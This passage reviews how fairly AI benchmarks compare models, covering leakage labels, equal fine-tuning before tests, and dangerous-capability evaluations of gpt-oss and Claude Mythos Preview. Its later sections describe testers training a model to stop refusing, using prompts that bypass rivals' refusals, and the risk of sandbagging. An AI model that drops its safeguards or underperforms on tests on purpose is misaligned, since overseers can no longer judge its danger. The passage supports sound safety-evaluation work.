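The training portions end before the test period begins, so using them does not reveal the outcomes. A copy from elsewhere may include the test period, so the rules require a "Yes". *fev-bench* (2025), a competing benchmark, draws the same distinction and argues that a model with either kind of training should not be called zero-shot.

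Submitters fill in both labels themselves, in a small file sent with their results. They have to choose "Yes" or "No", whereas MTEB lets submitters leave the question open, so a developer who isn't sure what a large training collection contains has to guess. A model that saw one benchmark dataset gets the same "Yes" as a model that saw them all. Since October 2025 the board has also shown whether a submitter published the evaluation code. Rerunning this code can confirm the score, but a model that memorized the test series would get the same score again.

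### What happens when a board hides the flagged models

The GIFT-Eval leaderboard flags models whose developers report leakage, so readers can filter them out. Readers can then compare the unflagged models with one another, provided that their developers answered truthfully. *TS-Arena* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that leakage inflates the flagged models' scores and so prevents meaningful comparisons even with the flag. But the flag gives no way to estimate how a flagged model would have scored without the leak.

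Removing a flagged model can even change the order of the others if the board averages ranks across datasets. Suppose models A and B are clean and model C has seen the test data:

| | Datasets 1 to 3 | Datasets 4 and 5 | Average rank | Average rank without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 | (removed) |

B leads while C is in the table, and A leads once C is removed, though neither model's forecasts changed. C ranked between them on the last two datasets, which made A's losses to B count for more. If a board hides C's row but keeps the old averages, C's leaked scores still affect the ranking. Boards that hide flagged entries should therefore recalculate the ranks. The same applies to Elo ratings, which also depend on which models are included.

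### Declarations that nobody can check

Self-declared labels work best for models whose developers publish their training data. The *fev-bench* paper notes that this information is already available for every pre-trained forecasting model with open weights. On MTEB, outsiders can run closed commercial models only through the company's service, and they have to trust that the service always provides the same version of the model. If the company lists no training data, the label should be "unknown", which does not mean that the model's training data is free of overlap with the benchmark. ARC Prize's Community board has a similar weakness, since it relies largely on developers' own scores.

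Some overlap is also hard to declare because it comes in degrees. A forecasting model might never have seen the test series for one city's electricity use but have trained on a neighbouring city's figures for the same weeks. If a heatwave raised demand in both cities, the training data would show when it happened. Under GIFT-Eval's rules, the model's developers could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about leakage. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) criticises benchmark designers for adding defences against leakage without first working out how many forms it can take.

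New datasets help for a while, but the next generation of models can train on them, as the *fev-bench* paper points out, so a benchmark built from them soon depends on declarations too. Organizers can avoid this by keeping the test data secret, as ARC Prize does for its contest, or by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, as TS-Arena does. However, secret data makes it hard for researchers to see where their models fail, and waiting for outcomes can take months, so both designs suit an occasional final test better than everyday development.

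### Separate tracks: MLPerf

An older solution is to rank unlike entries separately. MLPerf, a benchmark from 2018 that the industry consortium MLCommons now runs, measures how fast computer systems can train and run neural networks. A chipmaker could cheat in such a contest by using an easier network, so MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division for training, all entrants must train a model equivalent to the reference model on the same data, and may change only certain settings. In the open division, they can change the model and the training method but must still solve the same problem with the same data.

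A closed-division result shows only that one system did the same job faster than another. A fast result in the open division could come from a better chip, a better network or both, so that division can show what is possible but is poorly suited to comparing chips. Entrants also review one another's submissions before publication, and as competitors they have a strong motive to find violations. Developers who fill in labels for MTEB or GIFT-Eval don't necessarily face that scrutiny.

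TabArena already applies part of this idea to tuning, since readers can compare default entries with default entries. It also gives each model the same number of tries, which resembles a closed division for everything that happens after a dataset arrives. Extending the closed division to pre-training would be harder. MLPerf can prescribe the network because it compares the machines that run it, but readers of TabArena or MTEB want to compare the networks themselves. The organizers could still prescribe the training data, but commercial companies would have to retrain their models to take part.

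## Giving every model the same training before the test

Organizers can give every finished model the same short fine-tuning just before the test, instead of prescribing its pre-training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The Olympic organizers didn't ban such training, and it became common among athletes.

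### Practising the task without seeing the test

Training a model on test data, meaning the actual test questions, is widely considered cheating. But developers commonly, and often deliberately, train models on the test task, which means giving them practice with questions of the same kind. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of its pre-training text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mix of training data partly based on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10% of the text.

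*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact copies, near-duplicates and close paraphrases. A training task can pass all three checks and still be excellent preparation for the benchmark.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Outsiders could hardly police it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most language models have no public figures even on how much their training data overlaps with test data, and that third parties can't measure this overlap without access to the training data.

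### Newer models against older ones

To estimate how much this practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models not yet tuned for chat). They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these training methods around then. The main tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

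Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so a plain average would be misleading. The team instead fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is the computation used in pre-training. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c*ₑ marks the scale at which models start to beat guessing. The last term is random noise. The important number is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same pre-training computation.

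When the models were tested as released, θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. θ then fell to within about half a point of zero on both tests. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

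The team also created such an advantage on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the larger pre-2023-cutoff models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups then received the same further fine-tuning, the difference fell below one point. The method can therefore cancel a head start that came from training on the task, which is encouraging for comparisons with specialists.

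The newer models probably lead on MMLU because they are better at lettered multiple-choice questions, not because they memorized the test questions. Two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had almost no advantage under this scoring method. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, newer models led by more than 11 points on both benchmarks. Memorized answers should have helped in either format.

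Despite these results, the newer models may still have had some other advantage. In a related regression, the standard error of the remaining difference on GSM8K was 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with a real advantage of up to about six points. The newer models also kept a significant lead on two harder tests. Fine-tuning reduced the lead from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

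When two models perform equally well after the same amount of pre-training computation, the comparison can also hide progress that users care about. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of pre-training computation, but the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

### Two invented models

Suppose that models A and B both lose 20 points on a benchmark if they have never practised its format, and that every 10,000 practice questions halve the remaining loss. If *P* is the score a model would reach with unlimited practice and *n* is the number of practice questions it has seen, its score is

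$$P - 20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n/10{,}000}$$

Model A can reach 70% and saw 20,000 practice questions during pre-training. Model B can reach 75% but saw none. An evaluator now fine-tunes both on the same new questions:

| Questions in the shared fine-tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| 40,000 | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Unlimited | 70.0% | 75.0% |

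Model A leads by ten points as released, but Model B leads by about four after both are fine-tuned on the same 40,000 questions. With only 10,000, A still wrongly ranks first because of its earlier practice. The fine-tuning therefore has to be long enough that more practice would make little difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state this as an assumption of their method. They take the fact that older models caught up as some evidence that the fine-tuning used enough data.

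This effect could be large in current models. *No Second Run* (2026) compares a new base model, 801-30B-A3B, with its rivals after identical fine-tuning, because the ranking of base models often changes once they are tuned. The new model kept its place, ahead of two rivals and behind a larger one. But its pre-training included 134 billion tokens of agentic data, mostly records of AI agents working on software, while the fine-tuning used about 6 billion tokens. If a rival was pre-trained on much less agentic data, the shared fine-tuning might not have made up the difference.

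### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Fine-tuning also changes the evidence for emergence, a pattern in which models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale and then improve quickly. Among the older models tested as released, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² pre-training operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about one twenty-third as many and roughly the scale of Pythia 410M.

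The score also rose more smoothly after the fine-tuning. A straight line relating the score to the logarithm of computation explained 95% of the variation, up from 63% before. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 practice problems lowered the starting point to about one seventeenth of its original value.

Part of the apparent jump therefore came from the test format. Small models' bias towards option A, for example, can make them score below their actual ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise on MMLU when they used a score that gives credit for assigning some probability to the right answer, although other researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring.

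Emergence shrank but did not disappear after the fine-tuning, since the smallest models still did no better than guessing. But a sudden rise in scores among released models is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability, and fine-tuning smaller models can indicate earlier what larger ones will do.

### Do benchmarks agree more after fine-tuning?

If practice distorts scores, removing its effect should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training portion, tried three learning rates each time, and kept the version that did best on validation questions.

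Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When every model received the same training before the test, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test, had agreed poorly with the others, but its average rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five worked examples in the prompt takes much less compute than fine-tuning, but it raised the overall average only to 0.61.

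However, agreement doesn't show that a ranking is useful. Ranking the models by size on every benchmark would produce perfect agreement but wouldn't help someone choose between two models of the same size. Much of the agreement in this study seems to come from size and pre-training computation. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about which model was better in more than a third of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues expected weaker agreement within a size group, because grouping by size removes the main difference between the models.

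The choice of the 24 benchmarks also favoured the method. The team dropped five others, including MedQA, because more than a fifth of the models, most of them very small, did not improve after fine-tuning.

Evaluators may be able to get a similar ranking of base models without fine-tuning them by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, so evaluators can't use this method for most finished products.

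Fine-tuning can also hide real differences between models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 27 small models on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The models' perplexities had ranged from 89 to 384 (lower is better), but their GLUE scores all fell between 50.0 and 53.1. Five networks with no pre-training scored between 50.9 and 52.6.

The models had only 16 million parameters, and their pre-training apparently didn't help with GLUE, so this result may not apply to larger ones. Evaluators could still check for the problem by including an untrained network. If it does as well as the others after fine-tuning, the scores are weak evidence of what the models learned earlier. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, larger models still scored much higher than smaller ones after fine-tuning.

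### Reinforcement learning without a training set

Equal fine-tuning needs suitable training questions, and many benchmarks don't supply them. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has no official training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which training data is chosen from outside the benchmark. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy varied by more than 16 points between datasets on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

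Their alternative trains each model before the test using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. The first stage uses one question with a known answer. The model tries it many times, and correct attempts earn the reward, which teaches the model what kind of response the benchmark expects. The second stage uses the benchmark's own questions but not their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns the reward.

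On MATH500, changing the first-stage question altered the result by less than one point. Because the model practises on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

The method raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91. Published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning had led their base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost vanished when all of them went through the two stages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead. It was trained on a stronger model's answers, which may have given it abilities that the base model lacked.

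Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning actually reflect familiarity with the task. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the scores before and after alignment come from different test conditions. The earlier scores are from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could hurt a model trained to reason at length. In one Llama comparison on MATH500, the base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the fine-tuned version fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The base model's rise explains most of the narrowing of the gap between them, but the change in conditions may have contributed.

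The second stage also teaches a model to give in one try the answer it would otherwise reach by voting across many tries. A base model may catch up because its most common answer was already right, even though many of its individual answers were wrong. In that case, the earlier fine-tuning had made the specialist more reliable without enabling it to solve many new problems. The added reliability would still help a user who asks each question once.

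Rewarding the most common answer has the same weakness as voting, since a model that usually gives the same wrong answer learns to give it more often. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a medical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. They also advise against using the method on coding tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness.

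Scores on this benchmark were much higher with both stages. Google's MedGemma 4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models came close to the doctors' score. For a small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning.

### Potential, products and closed models

A model's score after equal fine-tuning shows how well it can adapt, while its ordinary score shows how well it works as released. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a blog post about the ranking study, recommends ordinary leaderboards to people who want a model that works immediately and the adapted rankings to people who plan to fine-tune one. By that advice, the invented Model A suits the first group and Model B suits the second.

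The method also requires access to a model's weights or to a service that fine-tunes it. Outside evaluators can get neither for many leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault, and that this kind of evaluation would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help anyone compare HRM with Gemini now. Even with a company's tuning service, evaluators would depend on settings they can't inspect, so the training might not be the same for every model.

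Even with open models, this approach takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and 400 for testing. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save some of this by using fewer benchmarks, since the rankings of adapted models agree so well across benchmarks. That works for broad comparisons across model sizes, but the rankings agree only weakly for similar-sized models, so evaluators would still need several benchmarks to choose between them.

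### When a specialist has nothing left to learn

A specialist may already have learned all it can from a benchmark's training data. More training would leave its score about the same, while a generalist's score could rise a lot. The comparison is still fair to the specialist, because it has already had that training. If its lead disappears, the lead probably came from the earlier training. A lead that remains may come from a better design or from something the specialist learned that the shared data doesn't teach. Jeong and colleagues' medical models, for example, kept only a small lead over their base models on exam questions after both had the same fine-tuning.

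Further training can make a finished model worse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for Llama 3 8B and several other models because the usual setting reduced their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues kept a model's original score when fine-tuning did not improve it. A comparison that includes specialists needs the same rule, because otherwise it could penalize models that were already fully trained.

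The shared training data must also be extensive enough to bring the generalist close to its best performance. NVARC trained on millions of samples, so fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred public ARC tasks would not be equivalent. A fairer test would train the language model on NVARC's data. The training method matters too, since a simple procedure like the one Roye-Azar and colleagues used on Llama may leave a model well short of what it could achieve.

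Giving every model the same fine-tuning can't settle the claim that HRM learns from very little data, because a language model would still benefit from its pre-training. If the language model beat HRM after training on the same puzzles, it would be the better starting point for an ARC system, but HRM might still have learned more from each example. ARC Prize's comparison of HRM with an ordinary transformer is a better test of that claim, because neither network was pre-trained.

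Fine-tuning a generalist on one benchmark also makes it more of a specialist and may make it worse at other tasks. The new score applies to the tuned version, and a buyer can't assume that this version still drafts contracts or writes software as well as the original.

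## Dangerous-capability assessments: what counts as a fair test

Someone who wants to misuse a general model for a single purpose doesn't care, as a buyer might, whether fine-tuning has made it worse at its other jobs. Risk assessors therefore ask what people could make a system do if they tuned it, gave it tools and tried many times. Giving every model the same fine-tuning helps to rank models, but it doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous.

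Testers can wrongly judge a general model safe if they test it without the tuning, tools or extra samples that a user could add. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such additions improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Testers can also mistakenly treat a narrow specialist's high score as a sign of broad danger, although the system may handle only one step of a harmful project.

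Underestimating a model is especially easy after only a few attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. A user who made ten more attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight language models. Once people have downloaded such a model, the company can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and anyone with the skills can train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model for misuse before the release, to see how dangerous a capable adversary could make it.

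OpenAI assumed an adversary who has machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests. It then used reinforcement learning to make one version as good as possible at biology tasks and another at cybersecurity tasks.

An ordinary test would have been badly misleading on long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score was a poor measure of its knowledge. The specially trained version beat the experts' estimated 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing.

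The other main biology tests check practical laboratory knowledge. This table shows how the biology version did:

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Above the estimated 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answer (80%) | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
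| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on faulty lab protocols | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench, 52 questions on unpublished protocols | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

The expert figures for the last three tests come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model card puts o3 first on the multiple-choice test too, but it used a slightly different version of gpt-oss.

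On cybersecurity, the special training barely helped. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. On harder challenges held back from training, the tuned model's score was within sampling error of the original's and three points below the o3 score reported in the model card. On five simulated networks that required longer attacks, every model scored zero without help.

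The models did well on the easiest challenges, so a tester who used only those would have overestimated the danger. Most failures on the harder tasks came from weak general skills, such as managing time or sticking with a promising approach. More practice at cybersecurity puzzles didn't fix these problems.

The realistic number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. OpenAI's main score for the challenges was pass@12, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional ones. They think an attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but that doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. In biology, voting over many answers didn't raise the scores.

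### Comparing a tuned model with untuned rivals

OpenAI did not give the models in its biology comparison equal conditions:

| System | Special biology training | Web browsing | How testers got past refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, biology version | Yes | Yes | Training |
| OpenAI's o3 | No | Yes | A version without the usual refusals |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | No | No, except for R1 in some outside tests | Prompts designed to bypass them |

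This would be an unfair way to rank the models, but OpenAI wanted to answer two other questions. One was whether a tuned gpt-oss would reach "High" capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines this level in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold. The tuned gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, so it was probably below the threshold too, if OpenAI was right about o3.

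OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would add much to what people could already do with open models. The uneven conditions probably exaggerate the tuned model's lead over its open rivals, which might have scored higher with the same training and tools. If even this exaggerated lead is small, the release added little, so the unequal treatment strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

It also makes the study a poor guide to the danger from open models in general. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities, and say they couldn't afford to give every model the special training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether someone could make Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking more dangerous than the tuned gpt-oss.

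Comparison with existing models is also a weak safety standard when used repeatedly, because each release can be only slightly more capable than the last while the whole series moves from harmless to dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The baseline changed even during their study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through. It relied on these newer models to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

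### The outside reviewers' criticism

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty protocols and created TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't available online.

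OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to let models choose among several candidate outputs in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in part of the cybersecurity work and expected little further gain. Another was to score open and closed models in combination, since a user might turn to an open model only when a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that the combined score would reveal little because closed models already answered most of its test questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a reasonable objection to the proposed calculation, but the risk from using both kinds of model together remains unmeasured.

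The remaining suggestion was to stop using ProtocolQA in the risk thresholds, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided a signal that the other tests didn't. The test mattered so much because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three of the four biology tests (METR, 2025). With 108 questions, a score near ProtocolQA's 54% expert baseline has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so chance could easily decide whether a model with roughly expert-level ability scores above or below the baseline.

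METR also recommended that OpenAI state what scores would count as High capability. OpenAI described a holistic judgment and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them or explain how it set them. Readers can check much of what OpenAI did to bring out the model's abilities, but cannot tell what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, while METR calls it only partially addressed.

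The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

### Claude Mythos Preview: exploiting flaws and finding them

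In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. To check this claim, outsiders had to compare the model with earlier ones, so equal test conditions mattered more than they had for gpt-oss.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the two skills separately. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Because the intervals overlap, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is somewhat uncertain from the index alone.

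Epoch gives two reasons why some people had thought the two models were equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one the selected organizations received. Several early comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes from the first four benchmarks in this table. AISI is the AI Security Institute.

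| Benchmark | Test conditions | Equal for the models compared? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | Up to 100 million tokens per run, usually five or ten runs | Equal token limit for nearly all models, but different numbers of runs |
| ExploitGym | One attempt per flaw | Same scoring rule for every model |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a full exploit | Other models get the better of two prompting conditions, but Mythos Preview's score comes from a published average |
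| SCONE-Bench | Success within eight attempts | Unclear, because Mythos Preview's 100% comes from a remark that it exploited every flaw tested |
| AISI's expert challenges | Five runs of up to 50 million tokens | Yes |

The AI Security Institute's results are the easiest to interpret. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on the expert challenges. On a simulated 32-step attack, with ten runs each and the same token limit, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten runs.

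Performance was still rising when the models reached the 100-million-token limit. The shared limit makes the ranking reasonably fair, but the scores are only lower bounds on what each model could do with more tokens. In the same tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, which represents industrial equipment. Epoch reports that in a later AISI test, the version given to the selected organizations completed that network in three of ten attempts.

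However, the simulations could overestimate the danger to well-protected companies. The simulations had no active defenders and didn't penalize the models for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because the best models had nearly solved every suitable public benchmark. Epoch instead counted serious flaws that 21 notable organizations had recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's program for these partners included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If the organizations searched 3.6 times as much code in May as in a typical month of 2025, an unchanged model might have produced the whole increase.

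There is also evidence that earlier models were good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, says small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's ability. But recognizing a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that those models could have done the same work.

In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier AI tools had apparently already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there. But code with few flaws left is a poor test for comparing tools, since even a much better tool would find little.

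Epoch sees clearer gains in how well Mythos Preview judges the severity of flaws and avoids false alarms. These improvements could save human reviewers a lot of time even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors. To measure the gain in finding flaws, researchers could give Mythos Preview and an earlier model the same unfamiliar programs, tools and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one finds.

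### Specialist biological models

The biology tests for gpt-oss work only on systems that can answer questions in words. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes narrow but highly capable tools trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins. Such a tool may be unable to answer any ProtocolQA question and still be very useful to an expert.

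OpenAI's "High" threshold could miss a specialist biological tool because it concerns help for novices, who may not know how to use the tool's output. The higher "Critical" threshold is more relevant because it covers models that could enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat. But a company's framework applies only to its own models, so it doesn't cover a tool from a university or another company. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls these tools a different threat surface from language models.

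RAND, a research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, assessed these tools directly in their 2025 index. Of the 57 advanced tools covered in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, reports that the index rates tools on their misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. Availability matters for risk because a powerful tool that few people can use may be less worrying than a weaker one that anyone can download. But including it means that the ratings shouldn't be read as a capability ranking. A Red rating also does not mean that a tool could carry out an attack. The index covered only state-of-the-art tools, so 13 Red ratings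 out of 57 do not imply that 23% of all biological tools are dangerous.

The index doesn't name the tools in its final assessment. This avoids giving malicious users a list of the most useful ones, but also prevents outsiders from checking individual ratings.

General models can also make specialist tools easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, focuses on agents that can plan, remember earlier steps and operate other software. An agent might supply some of the expertise a novice lacks, while the specialist tool supplies an ability the agent lacks. Testing each alone could miss what they can do together, much as a model's ARC-AGI-3 score without memory can hide how well it plays with memory. The brief also warns that biological tools differ in risk, and it excludes many used mainly for defence or analysis.

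The 2025 index was a snapshot, so RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to track new tools as they appear. A language model will help with the initial screening, and experts will review the tools that need closer attention. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. Like the self-declared labels on MTEB and GIFT-Eval, these estimates will depend on honest and accurate answers. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

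### What the frameworks say about elicitation

OpenAI's policies now address the risk that a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on those capabilities. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Under a related rule in the *Preparedness Framework*, testers must either overcome sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use, or assume a cautious upper bound.

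OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, Critical capabilities require safeguards even during development. The standard reduces the chance of releasing a dangerous model after a weak test, but it can also impose burdensome safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

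These rules still don't specify how much elicitation is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests. OpenAI considers the scores but makes a holistic judgment, as it did for gpt-oss.

Anthropic has moved towards flexibility too. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company keep its existing safeguards if an assessment found a model sufficiently far from the capability thresholds. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The main text sets no standard procedure for elicitation but promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

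Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evaluations, results and reasoning. In the report, Anthropic must also acknowledge significant absolute risks even if a model adds little to the risk from competitors' models, which addresses the problem Wallace and colleagues raised about a series of small steps. The policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to disclose how many attempts or how much computing each test used. Outside review is mandatory only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report both covers models that cross the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important safety information.

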